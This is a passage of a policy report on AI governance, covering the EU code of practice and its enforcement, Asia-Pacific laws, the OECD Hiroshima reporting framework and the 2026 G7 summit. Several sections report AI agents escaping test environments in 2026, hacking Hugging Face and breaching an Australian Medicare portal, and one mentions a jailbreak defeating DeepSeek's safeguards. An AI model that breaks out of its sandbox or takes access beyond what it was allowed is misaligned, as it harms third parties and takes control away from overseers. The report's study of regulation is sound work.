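The change on discrimination is the best evidence of company influence. Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become optional, and the third draft made it so. This does not prove that the companies caused the change, because the chairs heard from hundreds of others. The change was also hard to reconcile with the Act. CDT, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act itself gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of the risks to be covered. Other participants protested that the draft had also downgraded child sexual abuse material.

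The final text dropped the optional list and requires signatories to analyse systematically whether other risks, such as major accidents or harm to mental health, are systemic. This is stricter than the third draft, but Google and Microsoft kept part of what they had wanted, because discrimination is still not one of the four named risks that every signatory must assess.

The companies won concessions on copyright in the third draft of the code but lost some of them in the final version. The third draft replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with a commitment to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, finds that the final version replaced "best efforts" with unqualified commitments throughout the copyright chapter. But according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*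 (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), these commitments mainly cover material gathered by web crawlers and leave out other sources, such as what users type into a company's platforms.

The third draft removed the performance indicators that had accompanied each safety measure, as Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* notes. The draft also required companies to publish information about systemic risks only where necessary to assess or reduce those risks. The final version cut the safety commitments from 16 to ten and dropped the separate commitment to protect whistleblowers, although it still mentions non-retaliation as part of a healthy company culture.

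Despite resistance from companies, the code kept a requirement that signatories let independent evaluators test a new model with systemic risk. The exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

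### For and against writing rules with developers

Developers can help keep a code workable, and cooperating with them is quick. The experts finished the code in about nine months, while Torchio and Goodger report that Europe's standards bodies may take up to three years to write the technical standards for the rest of the Act. Companies that helped write a code may also be more willing to follow it. By March 2026, 24 providers had signed the code, including most of the leading Western developers.

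Critics object that companies can use their cooperation to weaken the rules. A voluntary code is of little use if the main developers refuse to sign it, so each of them has bargaining power that a campaign group lacks. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the drafters would therefore concede just enough to get those signatures.

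The drafts partly support this. Most of the documented changes between the second and third drafts favored the companies, but in the final version the experts restored some firm language and kept outside evaluation. Other groups also had influence. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, said that Parliament's negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The drafts cannot show any proposals the experts held back because they expected companies to refuse them.

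The most serious remaining gap concerns unreleased models. Torchio and Goodger point out that signatories need not give regulators a full report until a model is released, and recommend interim reports before then. They made this recommendation before the break-ins during tests in summer 2026, which seem to strengthen the case for it.

### Who signed, and what they gained

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and said that the other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. It had already called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper.

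Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign, but signatories have an easier way to show compliance and can expect fewer questions from the AI Office. The AI Office also promised them a lenient first year and said it would take their commitment into account when considering fines. The lenient year gave them only a limited advantage, because the Commission could not fine any provider during that time, including those that had not signed.

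### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to resolve compliance problems through "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these fall short, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Those powers allow it to demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules, in force since 10 August, on how outside experts may examine a model and how a company can defend itself before a fine.

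The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, explained the requests to Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many of these companies had published only a cursory summary of their training data, or none. A company that ignores a first request receives a second, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

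OpenAI and Anthropic soon became the main test because of the summer's break-ins, including one in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that providers should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) wrote in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

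On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Office had not announced any fine or restriction on a model.

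The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that arise from a model's development. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials and fits an accidental escape badly. If the lawyers are right, the strictest AI law in force for Western developers does not cover the stage at which these models caused damage.

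The AI Office also has few staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

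### Four approaches in the Asia-Pacific

Governments in the Asia-Pacific differ widely in what they require of a developer and in who can hold it to account.

| | What a developer must do | To whom it answers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Try to follow the law's principles and cooperate with government policy | A Cabinet body chaired by the prime minister | None in the AI law |
| South Korea | Tell users about AI and label its output; manage the risks of the largest models | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
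| China | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China | Warnings or suspension, and penalties under other laws |
| Australia | Obey general laws on privacy, consumers and computer crime | The regulator for each law, and the courts | Depends on the law |

**Japan** passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to encourage research and use. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the company guidance or advice, but the act contains no fines. Officials rely on companies wanting to stay on good terms with them. In October 2025, for instance, the government asked OpenAI to prevent its Sora 2 video generator from infringing the copyright of Japanese anime and games. The G7's Hiroshima code, which Japan championed, also relies on persuasion.

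**South Korea's** AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and comes closer to the European model. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but it promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The highest fine is hundreds of times smaller than the EU's and would matter little to a frontier developer.

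**China** is the only one of the four that requires official clearance before release. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must submit a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024.

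Much of this testing concerns political content, and officials can use registration for censorship as well as safety. The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a model that escaped during internal testing.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance with close links to the government. They promised to red-team their models, set up safety teams and protect their data and infrastructure. CAISI later found that a common jailbreak largely defeated DeepSeek's safeguards, which gives little reason to think the commitment made them strong. However, CAISI works for a rival government, and DeepSeek had promised to test its models, not to reach a particular score.

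**Australia** had no law written for AI developers when an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026. The government had proposed compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, but in December 2025 it decided to rely mainly on existing laws. These laws fit the breach poorly. Computer crime laws punish people who knowingly gain unauthorised access, but perhaps nobody intended this intrusion. Privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but that organisation may not know one has happened.

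The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules, according to the Australian publication Information Age. Under the EU code of practice, a developer that recognised such a breach as a serious incident would have had at most 15 days to make its first report.

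## The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting system

Japan's own AI law relies on persuasion, and Japan took the same approach when it chaired the G7 in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, the leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), a series of ministerial talks about generative AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the main independent study of what came of the process, lists intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use among the subjects discussed.

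### From the summit to an agreed text

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, did much of the preparation. Over the summer it surveyed the G7 governments, which named disinformation, copyright infringement and threats to privacy among the main risks of generative AI. In September the ministers agreed to write principles and a code of conduct for developers. The European Commission gave the public about a week in October to comment on the draft principles.

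The members disagreed about how much to regulate AI by law. The European Union was negotiating its binding AI Act, while Japan and the United States preferred practices that companies would adopt voluntarily. The governments left the question open. The leaders accepted at Hiroshima that members might use different policy instruments, and the code allows each jurisdiction to implement the actions in its own way. The EU could therefore treat the code as a stopgap until its law took effect, while Japan could treat it as an alternative to a law. The governments negotiated in private, so outsiders can't tell who wanted which clause.

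The G7 leaders issued a short statement on 30 October 2023, the same day President Biden signed his executive order on AI. They welcomed eleven guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct with eleven matching actions, and called on developers to commit to the code. They promised to update both documents as the technology changed, and told ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year. Ministers did so in December, adding principles for everyone who works with or uses advanced AI.

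### The eleven actions

The code borrows heavily from the promises that seven American companies had made to the White House three months earlier.

| Purpose | Action in the code | Nearest White House promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dangers | 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life | Red-teaming |
| Finding dangers | 2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release | Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses |
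| Informing others | 3. Publish a system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Public reporting |
| Informing others | 4. Share information about risks and incidents | Sharing information with companies and governments |
| Informing others | 5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk | None |
| Protection | 6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against disloyal staff | Protecting model weights |
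| Protection | 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | None |
| Identifying AI output | 7. Develop watermarks or other ways to trace content | Identifying AI-made content |
| Wider benefits | 8. Give priority to research on safety and social risks | Research on risks to society |
| Wider benefits | 9. Use AI against problems such as climate change and disease | AI for society's greatest challenges |
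| Wider benefits | 10. Help develop international technical standards | None |

All eight American promises have a counterpart in the code. Of the three additions, action 11 was probably the most influenced by other governments' concerns, since Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy that spring and the Japanese government had raised copyright with Sam Altman.

The code applies to "advanced AI systems" but has no compute threshold, so each company decides for itself whether it is covered. Much of the wording is also flexible. For example, companies should take "appropriate" measures against risk and trace content where "technically feasible".

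Very different practices can satisfy the same action in the code. Under action 1, a frontier developer might test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and add safeguards once the model passes a set level of capability. A firm with five employees that builds on somebody else's model could hardly run such tests. It might instead list the tools its AI agent can access and work out what the agent could do with them unsupervised, and it too would have identified and evaluated risks. The code suggests methods such as red-teaming but doesn't set a level of danger at which a company should hold a system back.

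Action 7 leaves companies as much room. One company might put an invisible watermark into every image, and another might attach a signed record of where the file came from. A company whose chatbot produces only text might decide that no watermark is reliable enough yet and instead tell users that they are talking to a machine. All three could say they follow the code, even though the chatbot's notice would not reach someone who later reads the copied text on a website.

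### The reporting framework

The G7 had promised some form of monitoring in the code but had not described it. At Trento in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers committed to developing monitoring tools with the OECD's help. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes the trial that followed, in which 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire from July to September 2024. None were from France or Italy. They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, universities and firms that sell compliance audits. The organisers then set out to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes, build an online form and design a brand that participants could display.

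The OECD opened the finished framework on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris AI summit. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had committed to report. Twelve had reported by 23 April, about a week after the deadline. Amazon, the last, published its report on 31 October.

The questionnaire, published as the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, each corresponding to one or more of the code's actions. Sixteen questions concern risk and security. The remaining sections cover public information about AI systems, company governance and incidents, tracing AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. Only one is a yes-or-no question. Some questions cover several topics. One on security, for example, covers how the company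 protects unreleased model weights, how it handles weaknesses, how often it reviews its security, and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Companies can write as much or as little as they like, and can describe one model or the whole business.

Nobody audits the companies' answers. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The company attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full. The company's name and logo then appear under the "HAIP Brand", which does not certify compliance with the code.

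The OECD may delist an organisation that fails to update its report within a year, ignores a request for more information, or turns out to have given inaccurate answers or acted against them. Delisting is the only penalty. The OECD's staff don't check the substance of reports, so a journalist, an employee or a regulator would have to discover any inaccuracy or breach.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. The new form separates companies that develop models from those that build applications or only use them, so each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also adds questions about AI agents. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so a reader can count how many organisations report a practice and see what each means by it.

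### How many organisations have reported

Published accounts give different totals for the first round, mostly because reports kept arriving. The OECD's dated list of submissions settles the matter.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 17 | A list of the first reporters that leaves out two very small ones |
| 19 | Reports published by 23 April 2025 |
| 20 | The same reports plus one from TELUS Digital in May, which the OECD analysed that September |
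| 24 | Reports published by late November 2025, which Bogen and colleagues analysed |
| 25 | All reports published in 2025, the last of them on 29 December |
| 35 | Reports published in 2026 up to 19 November |

The figure of 17 comes from *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. The two missing organizations are MGOIT, a Romanian firm, and West Lake, a small American research and education service. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* wrongly states that the 2025 study covered all 25 reports, since the last five appeared after the study did.

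Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026, apparently including Google. Nine did not, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks. Their 2025 reports are still on the list, although they are more than a year old.

No French organisation took part in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and promoted the scheme. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and the freelance marketplace Malt. No organisation based in Britain or Italy has reported in either year. Only a handful of the 35 reports come from companies that train leading models, so the total is a poor measure of how well the framework covers frontier AI.

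At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to complete the new form. About 20 of them had published a report by 19 November. The rest can still do so, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

### What the OECD found

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, presents "preliminary insights" from the first 20 reports. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises its ten main findings. Large technology companies had more advanced evaluation methods and focused more on risks to society as a whole. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* found that smaller organisations concentrated on dangers in their own sector. Developers of highly capable models reported capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies commonly described several layers of protection, such as filtering training data, releasing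 a system in stages and monitoring it in use.

The reports also revealed some gaps. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only some larger firms were trying out watermarks or signed records of origin. Companies worked more with universities and governments than with civil society. Those selling to consumers published documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses mainly put this information in contracts. The public can't read these contracts, although action 3 of the code calls for public reporting.

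When the OECD (2025) announced the study, it said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that developers say they are taking such steps, because the OECD analysed the companies' own descriptions and could not compare them with what the companies did.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports more critically, surveyed 110 people in the AI field, and interviewed some of the people who designed or used the framework. They found that most companies did not clearly separate practices already in place from those they were planning or testing. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. The reports were hard to compare because thirteen covered the whole company, ten mixed company policies with particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some of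 the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, and referred readers to documents they had published elsewhere.

The survey is weaker evidence than the reading of the reports, because the researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The study also discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to its publisher, the Brookings Institution, and that one of its ten authors has since joined Amazon. If anything, these ties make its criticisms of large developers more credible.

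Analysis of the second round has only begun. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026, introduces the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. A fuller study will also cover any reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* followed on 1 December. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use AI agents. Twenty of these reported specific ways of identifying risks from agents, and 16 described how they account for agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime. Only eight described assessing an agent together with its tools, memory, data and connections to other systems. This last figure is the most useful so far, because an agent that is harmless in one setting may do damage in another. Several of the break-ins of summer 2026 began in test environments that turned out to be connected to the internet. Anthropic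 and OpenAI, whose models carried out some of those break-ins, both reported in this round.

### Two reports compared

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their first reports on the evening of 15 April 2025. Bogen and colleagues count 30 pages in OpenAI's report and 10 in Anthropic's. Microsoft's report is the longest, at 60 pages.

The first question is how the company defines and classifies different types of risk. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains that the company tracks several categories of risk under its Preparedness Framework and keeps a scorecard of what a model can do and how much risk remains after safeguards. A model with a "High" capability score needs stronger protection. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers with a single sentence directing the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on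 Anthropic's website.

OpenAI tells readers that a threshold exists and that crossing it has consequences, while Anthropic tells them where to look. Readers can't tell from either company's answers whether it measured a model's abilities properly, which matters more than the name of the category.

Anthropic dealt with most of the form in the same way. Of its 39 answers, 33 do little more than refer to other pages, including its one-sentence answer to the long question on security. A few answers contain facts, for example that all staff have security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and that Anthropic has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats. But in the report Anthropic gives no test scores, describes no incident and does not explain who can stop a release.

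There is a reasonable case for answering by reference, since Anthropic had already written up its practices and copying them into the form would have created a second version to keep up to date. But a company can rewrite its website at any time. Someone who follows the links in 2026 may not find what Anthropic was saying in April 2025, so the report is a poor record of whether Anthropic's practices improved. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer inside the form, even if they only paste in existing text.

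### Developers that have not reported

Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral had published no report by 19 November 2026. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, was among the organisations that pledged in May to use the new form. Amazon had also pledged to use it but had not yet done so.

Meta's absence fits its refusal to sign the EU code of practice, and xAI signed only one chapter of that code. Avoiding the Hiroshima framework has even fewer consequences than refusing the EU code, because no regulator will ask the company for the same information instead. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek appear to be ineligible, because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, a related intergovernmental group, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI.

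### The case for unaudited reports

Business at OECD, which represents companies at the OECD, argued in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) that the common format makes it easier to compare how firms reduce risk and encourages governments to expect similar things of them. This is a modest benefit, but before 2025 a bank choosing between two AI suppliers had no single set of questions that both had answered.

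Reporting also takes little extra work, at least for companies that already document their work for a regulator. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU AI Act and the EU code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that 80% of the questions touch on European requirements, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, match them strongly or partly. A company can therefore reuse some of its European paperwork. What it writes for the OECD is public, whereas much of what it tells the EU's AI Office is not.

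Filling in the form can help a company even if no outsider reads the result. Several participants told the OECD that the process had clarified who was responsible for what and got engineers, lawyers and executives talking to each other. It is more likely to help a firm whose safety procedures are new than a frontier developer with a large policy department.

The process has also spread beyond the G7. Japan launched the HAIP Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the process's aims, and by March 2026 it had 66 member countries and regions. A separate Partners' Community of 38 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the World Bank, helps these governments put the process into practice and encourages developers to report. Few other AI arrangements include so many governments, but the Friends Group is easy to join because it imposes no duties. Bogen and colleagues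 found in January 2026 that organisations from 13 of the member countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, were not eligible to report.

### The objections

The most serious weakness is the lack of verification, because a developer with weak security can, by writing well, submit the same report as one with excellent security. The OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* presents the software company Salesforce's view that openness can help a firm compete. Openness helps in this way only if customers can tell strong practices from weak ones, and Bogen and colleagues doubt that the reports allow this. They also point out that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose their shortcomings.

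Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage others from taking part. This is a fair objection to rankings based on unchecked statements, because a company that admits to a gap would score worse than one that hides it. If an outsider checked the answers, the company that hid the gap would do worse.

Full audits of every report would be expensive and would probably drive small firms away. As a cheaper step, Bogen and colleagues suggest that each company state which parts of its report an independent auditor has examined, when, and with what result. This would add little cost for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are among the few companies whose reports matter most. They and the two other signatories of the White House Accord have already promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

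The OECD's findings probably also make the industry look more careful than it is, because companies that are proud of their procedures have more reason to describe them. Even among the seventeen organisations that joined the task force that helped shape the framework, fewer than half had submitted a report by the time of the Brookings study. The Brookings researchers propose that governments in the Friends Group consider reports when they award contracts or funding. This would give developers that want those contracts a reason to report, but also a stronger reason to make their answers sound good.

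CAIDP, a member of the Partners' Community, welcomed the first reports but told the G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments could not give people's rights enough legal protection. It asked them to turn the principles into enforceable law. Defenders of the code can reply that the G7 has no power to legislate, and that a binding text would have needed agreement between governments that disagreed about regulation from the start. The reports could still help national regulators. If a company's answers to the OECD contradicted what it told the AI Office in Brussels or its American customers, officials with the power to demand documents would know which statements to investigate.

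## The G7 summits of 2025 and 2026 and the dispute over access to US models

The Hiroshima code of 2023 was about how developers should behave. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the G7 leaders turned to getting more businesses and public services to use AI. A year later at Évian, France, most of them worried about whether the US government would let their countries use the best American models.

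### Kananaskis and the adoption of AI

The G7 leaders' main AI text of 2025 was the Statement on AI for Prosperity. It announced a GovAI Grand Challenge to find AI tools for public services, a G7 AI Network for members to share such tools, and a roadmap to help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. These firms often lack the computing power and trained staff of large companies. *G7 France*, a collection of essays on the Évian summit, calls the statement part of a "major step forward".

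The roadmap consists mostly of each government's domestic measures. In the version that the G7 (2025) published, Britain lists more than £1 billion to expand a public computing service that academics, public bodies and small firms can use for free. It also lists the extension of the existing BridgeAI programme to more industries. The United States lists its AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration had written for domestic reasons.

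Members could agree on all this without settling how far to regulate developers. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that digital technology accounted for 47% of the commitments in the Kananaskis declarations. However, the statement and roadmap gave frontier developers no new duties.

### The first talk of trusted partners

On 12 June 2026, three days before the Évian summit opened, the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that the order treated allies and adversaries alike. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that no European bank had yet received Mythos, which finds flaws in computer code, and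 that the European Union was seeking access to study it.

At the summit's opening dinner, several delegates talked with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about a way around the ban that would give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models. One diplomat told Rose and colleagues that the partners could be countries or companies, and another said to them that no statement on the subject was expected.

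Unlike the American programme of the same name, which clears individual organisations, this scheme could have exempted a whole country from the ban.

### The working lunch with company heads

The leaders met AI executives over lunch on 17 June, the last day of the summit. Trump brought Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton 2026) gives only one precedent for such a formal session, a meeting with internet executives at the 2011 Deauville summit.

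The National reported that France had invited 12 technology leaders. Five came from American companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Every other G7 country had one developer at the table, and so did India, a guest of the summit:

| Country | Developer |
|---|---|
| Canada | Cohere |
| France | Mistral |
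| Germany | Black Forest Labs |
| Italy | Domyn |
| Japan | Sakana AI |
| United Kingdom | Synthesia |
| India | Sarvam AI |

Bitter takes this guest list as a sign that the other members saw dependence on the United States as a liability and wanted their own AI industries. The presence of one company per country supports that reading. But several of these companies specialise in products such as images or video and do not compete with the largest general-purpose models, so the list reflected the governments' ambitions more than their existing industries.

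Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC (Constantin, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the members to coordinate limits on chip exports to China and agree on a shared framework for controlling access to the most powerful models. He also named cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence operations as dangers that called for joint action.

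Altman proposed a standing international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks, and help countries cooperate. An OpenAI official told Semafor (*AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026) that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared it to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 countries created the FSB after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate the supervision of banks and markets. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and each member has to put them into its own rules. A similar AI forum could agree on how to test a model for hacking ability, but it could not force a developer to have its model tested.

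The companies stood to gain from these proposals. Anthropic could not sell its two newest models anywhere at the time, and an agreement on access might have brought back its foreign customers. Limits on chips would also hold back Chinese competitors. A single set of tests would be cheaper for any developer than separate tests in each market, though the tests could also be better if governments pooled their specialists.

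Accounts differ on how much the guests agreed. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said countries and companies were "coalescing" around the idea of a forum, while people who described the lunch to The Next Web called it an exchange of views, according to Quartz. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, said, "I think the consensus was we need something."

### Positions on access

The United States was willing to talk with its allies about access but did not promise it. A White House official quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* said there was "an open line of communication with our allies" and that the president's team was still dealing with security concerns about Anthropic's model. Trump said little about access after the lunch and stressed that America was ahead of China. Lehane gave the clearest public account of a possible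 bargain in Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). He said the United States would lead the work on standards, which would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. But he was speaking for a company, and no American official publicly committed to those terms.

France, the host, pressed hardest for the US to share its models. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials now recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described the ban as a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He warned that American companies would lose value if they could switch off access like a light. He also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026), an Associated Press report.

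Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She said at the lunch that sharing was in both sides' "mutual interest" because they already used each other's technology and had interconnected financial systems. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that she also praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, likewise hoped for close coordination with Washington but admitted that Europe had to catch up.

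**Canada** wanted an American-led forum but also less dependence on America. On his way to the summit, Carney said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" and that the ban showed the need to "build out and diversify", according to the Associated Press's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). But at the lunch he was open to letting Washington take the lead.

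### What the leaders adopted

In his closing remarks, Macron listed the nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). Their subjects included cancer, Ebola, critical minerals, drug trafficking and migrant smuggling, but none was about AI as such. The leaders put their AI language into two other statements, on economic growth and on a safer digital space for minors.

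| Subject | Outcome at Évian | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finance ministers and central banks to discuss frontier AI | Adopted, without a deadline | Statement on growth |
| Cyber expert group to share more information | Adopted, "as appropriate" | Statement on growth |
| Impartial evaluations and common standards | Adopted for the safety of minors only | Call on minors |
| Platform of democracies for common AI standards | Announced, with details to follow | Macron's remarks |
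| US-led coalition or forum | Proposed by companies | Accounts of the lunch |
| Trusted partner scheme for countries | Discussed | Diplomats' accounts |

In the growth statement, the G7 leaders ask their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, together with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. A few meetings would satisfy this request, although several news reports made it sound like an order to assess how frontier models affect financial stability. The leaders also ask the G7 cyber expert group, which advises the finance ministries and central banks, to improve information sharing and identify good practices, and they encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other. The statement gives no member a right to use or test an American model.

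The phrase that seems closest to the proposals made at lunch is in the call on minors, where the G7 leaders write that science and policymaking benefit from "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" in the methods for assessing AI models. Bitter quotes this as a general agreement but omits the end of the sentence, where the leaders give the purpose as judging the "impact on minors' safety". The sentence also doesn't commit anyone to these practices, although the leaders promise soon afterwards to support research and evaluations. A government could cite it when asking how a chatbot affects teenagers, but it would be little help in demanding a test of whether Mythos can break into a bank.

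The leaders are more specific about children in the same text. They ask providers of conversational AI to build in default safety settings, parental controls and age checks. They also tell ministers to review progress by the end of 2026, but set no such date for the tasks on frontier models.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts. A few weeks earlier, in May, the digital ministers had praised the process's revised reporting framework as a "key multi-stakeholder platform". The ministers' support kept the framework going, but the leaders' silence suggests that it had become a low priority for them.

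### What became of the trusted partner scheme

The US government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, ending the ban that countries had wanted to be exempted from. Foreign access then grew through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix software flaws. The company had said it would add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

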